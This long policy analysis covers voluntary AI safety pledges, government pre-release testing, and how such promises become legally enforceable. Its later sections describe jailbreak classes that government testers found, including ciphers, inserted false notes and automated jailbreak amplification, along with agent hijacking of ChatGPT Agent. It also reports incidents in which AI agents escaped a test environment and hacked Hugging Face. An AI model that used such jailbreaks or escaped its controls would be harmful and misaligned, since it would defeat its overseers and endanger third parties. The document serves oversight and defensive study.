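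Under the text, the 30-day window runs up to the release to partners, although some press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on October 1 and to the public on November 15, the government's access could begin on September 1, two and a half months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would still fit the wording.

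During this period the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. These may include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, since an earlier part of the order directs Homeland Security to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The section on frontier models ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so officials can't use the order to turn the review into an approval process. However, the provision covers only "this section" and leaves officials' powers under other laws intact. That same summer, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

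Developers get little legal protection in return. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but it creates no right enforceable against the United States in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law.

The order sets out no steps after the testing, so it doesn't require the developer to fix the model, delay it or restrict who can use it, even if examiners find something alarming.

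### How 90 days became 30

Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the AI executive order on May 21. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in the newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

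Politico published a draft the next day. An editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, describes the signed order as nearly identical to that draft. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and identified two notable differences. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the May draft, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the departments must consult. SiliconANGLE (2026) also gives the 90-day figure, crediting Politico.

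Some industry officials had pushed for a 14-day window, according to BGR. Companies have little reason to argue over the length of a window they feel free to ignore, so the lobbying suggests that they expected consequences if they refused, or feared that Congress would later copy the number into law. They got most of the cut they wanted, but Trump's explanation didn't mention the window, so it is unclear whether their lobbying, his worry about China or something else shortened it.

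Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. Their approval is consistent with an order that places few demands on them, but it is weak evidence of that, because companies that depend on the government's goodwill might have praised a stricter order too.

### The unpublished framework

The departments finished the framework by August 1, as the order required. An official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also declined to disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials confirmed little beyond what was already in the order. The tests measure offensive hacking ability, and participation is voluntary, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US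 finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

Even the largest developers seem to have known little about the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios's reporting. Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had still not seen the details shortly before a White House briefing on August 4. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen only a draft, or only part of one.

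The White House planned to give the criteria for covered models, and the method of assessing them, only to developers and researchers who needed them. Tportal reported that an official told Axios that information isn't publishable just because it's unclassified. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefings may have to decide whether to join a framework whose terms they haven't seen.

Twenty-eight organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that national security or confidentiality might justify withholding some parts, but wrote that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They argued that smaller and open-source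 developers will be at a disadvantage if only the largest companies know the terms. They also warned that the review carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The order grants no such power, but outsiders cannot check whether officials stayed within the order without seeing the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

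De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release and asks what a fair procedure would need. She compares the June order with export controls, among other things. For decades the US government has kept its own assessment methods secret but published the technical limits above which export rules apply, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could work out its obligations in advance. Under the June order, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until the government tells it.

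A public threshold would have its own problems. Legislators have often based thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. Several American proposals set the limit at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts. But as De Mooy notes, more efficient methods let a dangerous model stay below the limit, and further training can give an existing model new abilities with little extra computing. She would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and then test those models directly.

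De Mooy also points out that the order doesn't define when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. She proposes letting the developer release the model after a fixed period unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also wants written explanations and a way to appeal to another authority. Such rules would protect developers from indefinite delay and make any restriction visible to the public.

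### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to

1. have insiders and outside experts red-team their models;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
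4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do and where they fall short;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

An outsider could spot a breach of some of these promises much more easily than others. A company that releases an important model without any report has clearly broken the sixth promise, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had given research too little priority.

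The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If those examples set a permanent standard, the promises cover almost every major model released since. If the standard moves with the frontier, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its rival's best without having to report on it. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and set no other end date.

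In May 2024, at the time of the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

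The framework must set out thresholds at which a severe risk, if not reduced, would be intolerable. The company assesses how close its models are to those thresholds and explains how it will keep risks below them. It promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't do so. None of the other pledges commits a company so directly to giving up a product.

The company decides when that promise applies, because it chooses the thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. It can keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model reaches it, or by raising the threshold when a model comes close. The company must explain publicly how it carries out the commitments. It may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or if the information is commercially sensitive and the harm from disclosing it would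 far outweigh the benefit to society.

### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which are not among CAISI's announced testing partners, but not Microsoft, one of the five developers with a CAISI agreement.

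The signatories promised four "layers of controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The first layer is internal controls, under which each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".

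In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and must ensure that the company fixes any issues they identify.

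An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions, so a weak control that works as planned would pass. For example, if a developer plans to check one conversation in a thousand for signs of weapons research and its software does so reliably, the auditor could confirm that the system operates as intended even if it misses almost every dangerous conversation. To judge whether the monitoring is sufficient, the auditor would need an outside standard.

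The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices themselves. The four layers give the government no access to models and no part in the audits. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, and say they are committed to the measures whether or not the law requires them.

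The signed promises had no dates. On September 29, a company could have taken two years to hire an auditor without breaking them. The dates came on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement issued that day, which gives different verbs to different tasks:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies "agreed to" form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce by then a process for putting internal controls in place.
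- By January 31, 2027, they "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

Outsiders could check the December tasks fairly easily if the companies named their auditors. But on controls, those tasks call only for announcing a process for introducing them. The order of the dates is also awkward, since auditors could start work a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. The January standards are internal to the companies, which agreed only to aim for a board committee to meet, so a company could keep to the agreement even if its committee never met. These terms come from the White House's descriptions of the agreement, which set no penalty for missing a date.

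### The terms side by side

The table compares the main terms. "Unpublished" means that the text is secret and the announcements don't mention the term.

| Text | Parties | Action promised | Trigger | Deadline for companies | Who verifies | Consequence of breach | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandums, 2024 | US AI Safety Institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models; joint research on testing and reducing risks | A "major new model" | Before and after release; number of days unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
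| CAISI agreements, 2026 | CAISI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before and after release; targeted research | Unpublished | Before release; number of days unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| British memorandums, 2025 | British government with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Mainly wider use of AI; information-sharing and research with UK AISI | None | None for supplying a model | Nobody named | None in law | Either side can stop without legal liability |
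| Framework under the June 2026 order | Federal agencies and developers that choose to join | Access for up to 30 days; joint choice of trusted partners | Model meets a classified hacking threshold | Before release to trusted partners | Unpublished | None in the order | Decline to take part |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by 2024 | Eight promises, including red-teaming and public reports | For red-teaming and reports, release of a new model within scope | None | Nobody named | None | Lapse when similar regulation takes effect |
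| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Safety framework; no development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | Company's own risk threshold | February 2025 for the framework | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | None | Company can change its thresholds |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Trump with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, checking team, external auditor, board committee | Training or deploying frontier models | None when signed; dates in December 2026 and January 2027 added later | Internal team, auditor and board committee | None | No penalty for leaving |

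No published text includes a penalty for breaking its commitments, so any pressure to comply has to come from outsiders who learn of a breach. The pledges leave most of the checking to the companies or to people they appoint. Government examiners assess models directly under the American agreements, but none of the announcements makes them responsible for reporting whether developers kept to those agreements.

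The promises that are easiest to check are also among the easiest to keep. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework or hired an auditor, but the company can do either without changing a single release. Refusing to deploy a dangerous model could cost a great deal, and outsiders would struggle to check that promise because the evidence that the model was dangerous would be inside the company.

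### Giving access, doing research and acting on findings

The agreements and pledges combine three different duties. A duty to give access requires a developer to let examiners see a model. A duty to do research requires it to contribute staff, data or computing power. Only a duty to act on findings requires it to change its plans in response to what the examiners discover.

The American agreements and the June order mainly concern access, but the published wording doesn't show how firm the duty to provide it is. Under the 2023 commitments, companies promise outside red-teaming but can choose the outsiders. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider evaluations by their home governments where appropriate, but they don't promise to admit government testers. An auditor under the Accord will need some access to a company's systems, but the text doesn't specify how much.

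Joint research on mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk, appears most clearly in the 2024 American notice. The 2026 notice refers more vaguely to "targeted research", and Google DeepMind's work with UK AISI includes research on safety methods. This research can produce better safeguards for every developer, but it doesn't commit a company to use them in its next model.

The working agreements with governments are not known to require developers to act on findings. The 2024 notice mentions feedback, the 2026 notice mentions voluntary improvements, and the June order covers only access and the choice of partners. A secret clause might go further, but no government or company has claimed that one exists, and a clause requiring developers to follow CAISI's advice would seem inconsistent with an announcement that calls the improvements voluntary.

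Two of the public pledges do contain such a duty. The Accord requires each company to remedy "any issues identified", which would include problems that an outside auditor finds. But it doesn't define an issue, set a deadline for the remedy or require the company to hold back a model in the meantime. The Seoul commitments go further, since a company must not deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds. But the company's own assessment triggers that duty, so a government tester's warning matters only if the company accepts it.

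In the hypothetical nerve-agent case where the repair takes two months, what the developer must do depends heavily on the wording of each agreement. Under the CAISI agreements as announced, the developer could launch on time despite the testers' findings. The June order's framework wouldn't cover the model unless it was also exceptionally good at hacking. A signatory of the Accord would have to fix the problem but could do so after the launch. Only the Seoul commitments could require the developer to delay the launch, and only if its own safety framework treated this kind of help as an intolerable risk and its staff agreed that the model had crossed that threshold.

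## How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

A company can be sued over a promise it made voluntarily. Consumer protection agencies can sue if its public statements about its own practices are false. The company may also write the promise into a contract, or repeat it to investors who have their own legal remedies. Legislators can also turn the promise into a legal duty for a whole industry, as California and the European Union have done with parts of the AI pledges.

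### Deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main American law against unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect a consumer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

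Suppose a developer's website states that outside experts red-team every major model before launch, though no law requires the tests or the statement. If the developer skips the tests for one model and leaves the statement up, the statement becomes false, and the FTC could bring a case if such assurances matter to customers. The offence would be the false statement rather than the missing tests, so a developer that removed the statement early enough could skip the tests without deceiving new customers.

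American regulators built much of their privacy enforcement this way. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its promises about who could see users' information, and Facebook accepted an order against further misstatements. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under Section 5 alone, so a first case tends to end in an order. The company faces heavy penalties only if it breaks that order.

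In a similar current case, the FTC and seven states accuse the telehealth company Hims and Hers of sharing customers' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assurances about privacy, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The FTC has also applied deception law to claims about AI. Covington's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) cites the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

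Safety pledges are harder to enforce than claims about a product. A parent may choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for children, but few people choose one because its maker promised to share information about risks with governments. A court might therefore find the second promise immaterial to consumers, even if it matters to the public. A vague promise is also hard to prove false, and a promise about the future isn't false just because the company later changes its mind. The Federal Trade Commission would have a stronger case if the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept claiming to follow a practice it had abandoned.

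In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' behaviour against consumers' reasonable expectations. In it, the FTC says that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The FTC proposed the statement because President Trump had directed it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (FTC, 2026). A developer that restricts its model's answers without telling users might therefore face a deception claim over the restriction.

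### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating allegedly unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency began the investigation that summer, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

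The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026), which cited Axios. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. By November 4 the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company.

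The FTC has not announced which statements it is examining. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency requested marketing materials along with documents on incidents and safeguards. That request is the best sign that the FTC is examining safety claims, because an investigation only into how the agents got out would have little need for advertisements. But the public accounts of the demands don't mention the White House commitments or the companies' safety frameworks, so it is unclear whether the FTC regards those as statements to consumers.

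In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI for its public statements about its products' capabilities, its disclosures about their risks and any research on how consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September 2026 that companies must be accountable for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a developer would find it harder to blame an incident on unpredictable software.

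### Lawsuits by the states

California has already taken a developer to court over its assurances about testing. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he says lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI told the public its experimental sessions ran under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

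Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

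The suit combines two legal theories, and only one depends on what OpenAI promised. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can argue that false assurances misled the public. He also argues that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's safety. That claim would apply even if the company had said nothing about its testing, so a victory on nuisance alone would not settle whether a voluntary safety assurance can bind a developer.

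Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A lawsuit can compel answers that a reporter or customer cannot, so a breach is more likely to be discovered.

Other states have focused on harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states filed suits on October 14, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on November 17, accusing the company of lying to parents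 (Konnath, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, 2026). All these claims remain unproven.

Penalties apply per violation, so the total can grow quickly. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, Florida's maximum would be $1 billion. But these suits mostly concern assurances to people who use the product, so they offer less protection to the victims of a cyberattack or a weapon, who may never have read anything the developer wrote.

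### Contracts and statements to investors

A promise also becomes binding when a company gives it in exchange for something. OpenAI needed clearance from state officials to restructure in 2025, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of Politico's reporting. Bonta could bargain because OpenAI wanted his approval, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have no approval to withhold. A government department that buys AI could get a similar commitment by requiring pre-release testing in the purchase contract.

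When a company sells shares to the public, American securities law lets investors sue over material misstatements and omissions in its registration statement. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, including the possibility that new models will arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

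Such warnings protect the company as well as informing investors. A shareholder who later complained that Anthropic had tested a model too hastily would have been warned of that risk before buying. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi reads Anthropic as promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. Securities law can punish a false account of that policy, but it doesn't require a stricter one.

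### Laws built on voluntary practice

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, turned the main promise from Seoul into a legal duty. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, and they must follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that these developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. The law applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

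SB 53 also turned parts of the 2023 White House commitments into law. The promise to publish reports on new models became a duty to publish one with each new frontier model. The promise to share information about risks became, in part, a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Outside testing remains voluntary. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can lawfully report that none did.

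New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is another of these state measures.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating risks as well as paperwork. Since August 2, 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

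The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

### A duty to follow one's own policy

California enforces a policy that the developer writes and can change. Suppose a developer promises in its policy not to release a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent until its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Its new model can provide that help, the classifier blocks only 95%, and a competitor is about to launch. If the developer releases the model anyway, it breaks its own policy and the attorney general can sue. If it first lowers the figure in the policy to 95%, it can release the model without breaking the policy.

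SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. Customers, journalists and officials would therefore learn that the company had lowered its standard, and they could respond, although the model might already be on sale.

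Under the EU Act, lowering the figure wouldn't guarantee compliance, because the AI Office could still find that a 95% classifier left too much risk. American officials enforcing SB 53 would mainly ask whether the company had kept its written commitments.

A law of this kind gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development at a stated threshold, instead of promising to pause, can hardly break its word. Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language in most of the frameworks they studied. They also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. For example, if a developer tests the wrong version of a model, a court might find one violation, one for each missed test, or none.

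The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. A developer that expected to earn an extra $50 million by launching a month early would profit even if it were certain to pay the fine, unless the breach also drove away customers or counted as many violations. The law may have a larger effect on companies that never promised anything. It requires every large developer to publish a framework, so a company with one no longer competes against large rivals that have none.

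### Whether voluntary deals delay legislation

Companies that fear a law have a reason to offer voluntary promises, which leave politicians with less need to pass one. When the Public Health Responsibility Deal began in England, a minister presented it as faster and cheaper than legislation. The White House Accord fits the same account, since its signatories agreed to it in September 2026 while lawmakers' calls for regulation were growing. ABC News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson described the terms as voluntary commitments that set "expectations", and that Trump called them "morally" binding.

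Trump had already signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and he opposed slowing AI development, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Meanwhile, a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general, including Bonta, was urging Congress to regulate large developers immediately. These events fit the argument about delay but are weak evidence for it. A president who opposed regulation could have resisted a federal law even without an accord, so the timing doesn't show whether Congress would have acted without one.

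Defenders of voluntary deals can reply that the promises supplied the content of later laws, and this claim is better documented. Companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks. The EU's code and SB 53, both completed in 2025, then required frameworks from the largest developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. It adds that most risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are making some practices legal requirements. Legislators could study frameworks already in use instead of devising a requirement from scratch. The Accord itself says that writing its steps into law may make sense later.

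In California, voluntary practice may have made an AI law easier to pass while also limiting what it required. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires things that leading developers had already promised to do. After the incidents of 2026, Newsom signed two more bills to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, which suggests that visible failures can move legislators further than pledges do.

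Unlike safety frameworks, government testing before release has not become a requirement in American law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to give an unreleased model to CAISI or any other government body, and Congress had not written CAISI into law by May 2026. The testing began in 2024, around the time companies were agreeing to write safety frameworks, so timing doesn't explain why legislators required only the frameworks. A state can easily require a developer to publish a framework, but testing for national-security risks needs classified knowledge that no state government has.

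## Joint work on safeguards: what was found and fixed

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both let American and British government testers attack their safeguards. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get the finished product to help build a weapon or break into a network, whereas capability tests measure how much the model could help. Engineers can often repair the weaknesses that safeguard tests find.

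### From access to retest

Developers usually protect a chatbot in layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers, and monitor accounts to ban people who keep trying. Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests. A trick that yields one shocking reply matters much less, because someone making a weapon would need many accurate answers.

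Developers begin by giving government testers access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company supplied for UK AISI's tests of its protections against biological misuse: unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning its monitoring models wrote out as they judged a conversation. Anthropic provided the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the specific requests it prohibits and its classifiers' scores.

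The testers then attack, partly by hand and partly with software. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI specialists trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. After it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a detailed answer.

When an attack works, the testers report it to the developer, whose engineers assess the report and look for the cause. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week between May and August 2025, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with government testers during critical phases. The fix depends on the cause. After UK AISI's reports, OpenAI re-engineered parts of the product in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and trained some classifiers further.

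Retesting a fix shows whether it stops the whole attack method or only the reported example. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also tested its monitoring systems against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. When it previewed GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI described a similar routine for any reported jailbreak, in which its own staff reproduce the problem, reduce it and retest.

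### Why inside access reveals more

An outsider who attacks a public chatbot sees little more than whether it answers. Suppose the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous answers that remain. If the two layers fail independently, one request in 10,000 succeeds, so an outsider who sends 1,000 will probably see no failures. A tester with a model that never refuses can run 1,000 dangerous answers through the classifier and expect about ten to get past it. Engineers learn from those ten what the classifier misses, before an attacker who has found a way around the refusals exploits the same gap.

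OpenAI let UK AISI switch off individual protections during testing, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an easier model and adapt it to harder ones. Testers could also compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of the unprotected model. A model may respond to a jailbreak with confident nonsense, which testers can recognise more reliably if they know what it would have answered without restrictions.

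Testers who can see classifier scores find attacks faster, because they can tell when a change has lowered the classifier's estimate of danger and brought the attack closer to succeeding, even while the classifier still blocks it. Outsiders can't tell whether a failed request nearly succeeded.

This access also makes the findings harder to interpret, because criminals may not have been able to exploit every weakness the testers found. OpenAI pointed out that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures UK AISI identified, since they lack the inside information and would risk a ban. The testers' access is also limited. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their leading models, so they may find that a safeguard fails without learning why.

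### OpenAI's agent and its biological safeguards

CAISI's best-documented finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for a user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and in July 2025 it looked for ways to attack the released version.

The team found two new security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker manipulates an AI agent into working against its user. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

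OpenAI repaired the two flaws in one business day. CAISI's mix of skills probably helped, because a specialist in ordinary software security might have dismissed the flaws and an AI specialist might never have looked for them. OpenAI published the attack's success rate from before the repair but gave no figure for a retest.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and concerned biological misuse. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring systems, and others described errors in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would have missed those errors, because they lay in how OpenAI had connected the model to the rest of the product.

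By the end of the most intensive period, UK AISI could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques. Developing the attacks also triggered many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened", but published no before-and-after measurement.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's cooperation centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. American and British testers examined several versions, including the ones used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which they tested before those models were released. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic described five kinds in September 2025.

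| Weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| False notes inserted in a conversation could get it past early classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a form that the usual detection missed | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Ciphers and altered characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
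| Universal jailbreaks hid harmful text among harmless-looking material | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the finding to improve its safeguards |

The testers also questioned Anthropic's broader methods, including how much evidence it required, how it monitored models in use and how quickly it could respond to a problem. Anthropic credits them with revealing places where its account of the threats might need more evidence. It gives no success rates for the attacks, so readers can't tell how much any one fix helped.

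The government bodies confirmed parts of both companies' accounts. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote that the two companies had given them non-public tools and details of safeguards. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that UK AISI had found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Beaumont directs UK AISI, so he, like the companies, had an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST confirmed that CAISI had identified security problems at both companies. These statements make it very likely that the testers found real flaws, but the evidence that the repairs lasted comes almost entirely from the companies.

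### A classifier for nuclear questions

Anthropic's nuclear classifier grew out of a partnership that began in April 2024, in which staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level the company's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it in August 2025.

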